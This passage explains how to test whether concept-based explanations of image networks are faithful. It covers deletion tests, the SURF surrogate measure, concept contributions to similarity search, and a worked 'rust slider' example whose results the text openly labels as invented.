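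Kumar and Ahuja argue against using deletion tests to judge explanations at all (*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, CVPR 2026). In a deletion test, researchers delete the concepts that an explanation ranks highest and treat a large drop in the network's performance as a sign of faithfulness.

One objection to deleting a concept is that nobody knows how to do it completely without affecting other concepts. Setting a concept's value to zero doesn't necessarily make it absent. The other objection is that deletion can produce activations unlike any the network normally computes, so the network's output may have little to do with how it treats ordinary inputs.

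Some deletion tests are still useful, despite these good reasons to distrust a single deletion. When Elazar and colleagues deleted random directions from BERT, accuracy fell far less than when they deleted the same number of directions for parts of speech. The random deletions also disturbed the activations, so disturbance alone probably doesn't explain the larger drop.

### Measuring an explanation against the network

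The alternative to deletion is to calculate an output from the explanation, using a rule called a surrogate, and compare the result with the network's real output. Kumar and Ahuja think the surrogate should be simple because it represents the reasoning a person needs to get from the explanation to the prediction.

Earlier surrogates were more complicated. One rebuilt the network's whole embedding from the concepts and then applied the network's final layer. Another used an extra trained network, with about a million parameters, to do the rebuilding. Neither used the importance scores that the explanation shows to users, and their errors were measured only for the predicted or correct class.

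Kumar and Ahuja's measure, SURF (Surrogate Faithfulness), just multiplies the amount p of each concept in the image by its importance w for a class and adds up the results:

class score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Suppose an explanation gives stripes an importance of 3 for "zebra" and a mane an importance of 1. For an image with 2 units of stripes and 1 of mane, the calculated zebra score is 7. If the network's own score is 8, the error is 1. SURF averages these errors over all classes.

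SURF also turns the scores into probabilities and takes half the sum of the absolute differences. If the network gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the explanation gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the error is half of 0.4, or 0.2. The largest possible error is 1.

To test the measures, Kumar and Ahuja built three explanations whose ranking they already knew. The perfect one took its concepts and importances from the network's own final layer. The second had random importances, and the third had random concepts too. SURF's probability error correctly rose from 0 for the perfect explanation to 0.862 for the second and 0.883 for the third. With the surrogate that rebuilt the embedding, the explanation with random importances still got a perfect score. The original version of the surrogate with the extra network picked the same class as the real network 9% of the time for the perfect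 explanation and 98% of the time for the completely random one.

This check somewhat favours SURF, because SURF's formula is the same calculation as the network's final layer when the explanation is perfect. But the other measures' failures are still evidence against them, because a measure is no use if it can't be used to distinguish a perfect explanation from a random one.

Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven methods that find concepts automatically, allowing five concepts per output. The first two columns of results are for a network that recognises objects. The last column gives the average error in the scores of a network that recognises attributes of faces, such as glasses.

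| Method | Probability error | Same top class as the network | Score error, faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.195 | 99.2% | 3.16 |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7% | not tested |
| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4% | 2.83 |
| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9% | 5.55 |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6% | 6.87 |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 6.3% | 7.75 |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 0.2% | 6.77 |

A third network estimated people's ages from photographs. Ages calculated from the SAE explanation differed from the network's estimates by 3.67 years on average, while those calculated from the CDISCO explanation differed by 32.6 years. For comparison, the supplement to *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* gives the network's own average error as 5.14 years.

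Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful. This conclusion is fair for explanations that claim to account for the whole output, but harsh for some narrower uses. ICE's explanations matched the network's top class for 98.9% of images, though their probabilities were badly wrong. They might help explain why the network chose "zebra", but not how close it came to choosing "horse".

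One cause is that most of the methods learn each class's concepts only from images of that class, so they do badly when calculating, for example, a zebra score for a picture of a teapot. Only MCD and HU-MCD, which represent each concept by several directions instead of one, improved steadily when allowed more concepts.

SURF applies only to the final layer, so it can't test a control that acts halfway through a network. It also doesn't test whether the concepts are named correctly.

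### Explaining why two images are similar

A classifier gives each class a score that can be compared with an explanation, but a search system gives only a similarity score for each pair of items. *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors* (Roberts, Bevandić and colleagues, 2026) measures how much each concept contributes to that score. The same group carried out the study that reweighted clothes.

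The researchers remove a concept from the first image's embedding by clamping its SAE feature to zero, and record how far the similarity falls. They then do the same with the second image and add the two falls to get the concept's contribution.

Suppose the direction (1, 0) stands for stripes and (0, 1) for a neckline, and two shirts have embeddings (2, 1) and (3, 1). Their dot-product similarity is 7. Removing stripes from either shirt lowers it by 6, to 1, so stripes contribute 6 + 6 = 12. The neckline contributes 1 + 1 = 2.

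Roberts and colleagues tested the method on embeddings from six vision networks: ConvNeXt, DINOv2, DINOv3, ResNet50, SigLIP and ViT. They made collages of four small pictures so they knew exactly which objects each image contained. They then compared removing an object's concept from the embedding with blurring the object in the image or covering it with black, grey, white, random or average-coloured pixels.

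One check measured how far the whole set of embeddings moved, and another measured how far each altered embedding was from its nearest real neighbours. Lower is better for both. In DINOv2, removing the concept scored 0.29 and 0.65, while blurring, the best kind of masking, scored 0.36 and 1.06. Removal also did better in the other five networks, apart from a tie on the first check in DINOv3. On photographs of clothes, removal did better on average only when the SAE had at least about 200 concepts.

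These checks are useful for any control that edits an embedding, and they address part of Kumar and Ahuja's objection to deletion. But an edit that changed nothing would pass them perfectly, so a builder also has to show that the edit had an effect. In the collages, removing the shared objects from one image lowered its cosine similarity to the other in 91 to 95% of pairs, by an average of 7 to 21%.

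### What a recovered score leaves out

Roberts and colleagues next tested whether the contributions are enough to predict the similarity score. They computed the contributions of 1,500 concepts for 3,000 pairs of images, fitted a linear regression to 80% of the pairs and predicted the scores of the rest. They report R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average.

| Explanation | R², cosine similarity | R², Euclidean distance |
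|---|---|---|
| Contributions from removing concepts | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Multiplying the two images' feature activities | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Blurring parts of the image | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Gradients | 0.74 | 0.63 |

With 2,000 concepts, R² for cosine similarity fell to about −15. The regression estimated 2,000 weights from 2,400 pairs, so it was probably fitting noise.

The good results with 1,500 concepts are less impressive than they look because they partly follow from algebra. In an appendix, Roberts and colleagues prove that if the concepts reconstruct both embeddings exactly and similarity is a dot product, the contributions add up to twice the similarity. In the shirt example, the contributions of 12 and 2 add up to 14, which is twice the similarity of 7.

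The proof doesn't depend on what the concepts mean. Suppose we replace the directions for stripes and neckline with (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), which each mix the two. The first shirt then has activities of 2 and 1, and the second has 2.6 and 1.8. The contributions are 10.4 and 3.6, which again add up to 14. These directions match nothing a shopper would recognise, but they recover the similarity perfectly. (Cosine similarity and Euclidean distance aren't plain dot products, so for them the recovery isn't guaranteed.)

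R² doesn't depend on the concepts' names, so it would stay the same if someone swapped the labels "stripes" and "neckline", even though users would then draw wrong conclusions about the shirts they compared. Roberts and colleagues named each concept after looking at the image patches that activated it most, and they didn't test whether users understood the names.

A control can mislead users even when its name is correct. In one pair of collages, only the first contained a truck, but removing "truck" from it still made the two less similar. The second contained a car, and the researchers attribute the result to the wheels, windows and chassis that cars and trucks share. A user who read that "truck" made the images similar would expect to find a truck in both.

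To test whether people read the concepts correctly, a researcher could show one group how much each named concept contributes to the similarity of two images, then ask which change to one image would reduce the similarity most. A second group would answer the same question after seeing the same numbers with the names shuffled. If both groups did equally well, the names would not be helping people answer.

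### A rust slider

Suppose engineers search a collection of photographs of steel bridges, and the same network also rates how urgently each joint needs repair, from 1 to 5. A builder takes the difference in averages between 60 photographs with rust and 60 without, and uses it as the direction v for a slider labelled "Rust". **All the results in this table are invented.**

| Test | Invented result |
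|---|---|
| Held-out detection | AUROC is 0.95 on new photographs, but 0.82 when the ones without rust show mud or brown paint |
| Baselines | At α = 0.5, rust appears in 70% of search results, up from 30%. A direction for brown paint gives 45%, and directions from shuffled labels average 31% |
| Blind naming | 10 of 12 engineers name rust, and 4 also mention brown surfaces |
| Several strengths | At α = 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1, rust appears in 30%, 52%, 70% and 73% of results |
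| Preservation | At the same settings, 90%, 89%, 85% and 58% of results show the same type of joint as the query |
| Removal | The network's ratings match the engineers' 88% of the time, and 87% after removing v. Removing every direction from which a classifier can read rust lowers this to 70%, while removing as many random directions lowers it to 86% |
| Natural examples | In 40 pairs of photographs of the same joint before and after it rusted, the rating rises by 1.1 on average. Shifting the "before" embeddings along v to the same rust score raises it by 0.2 |

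The slider mostly finds rust, but it also responds to the colour brown. The builder should add mud and brown paint to the examples without rust, refit the direction and repeat the first three tests. The slider should stop at 0.5, because moving it to 1 raises the share of rust by only 3 percentage points and lowers the share of matching joints by 27.

The repair rating seems to depend on rust, or on something that usually comes with it, such as the age of the bridge, but it hardly depends on v. Removing v makes almost no difference, and real rust raises the rating more than five times as much as the slider does. The network must get most of its information about rust from other directions.

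The builder can therefore label the slider "Show more rust" and, until the new direction passes, add a note that the slider may also favour brown surfaces. A label such as "Importance of rust in the repair rating" would be false. Engineers also shouldn't use the slider to predict how the rating would change if a joint rusted further, since the 40 pairs of real photographs suggest that it would greatly underestimate the change.
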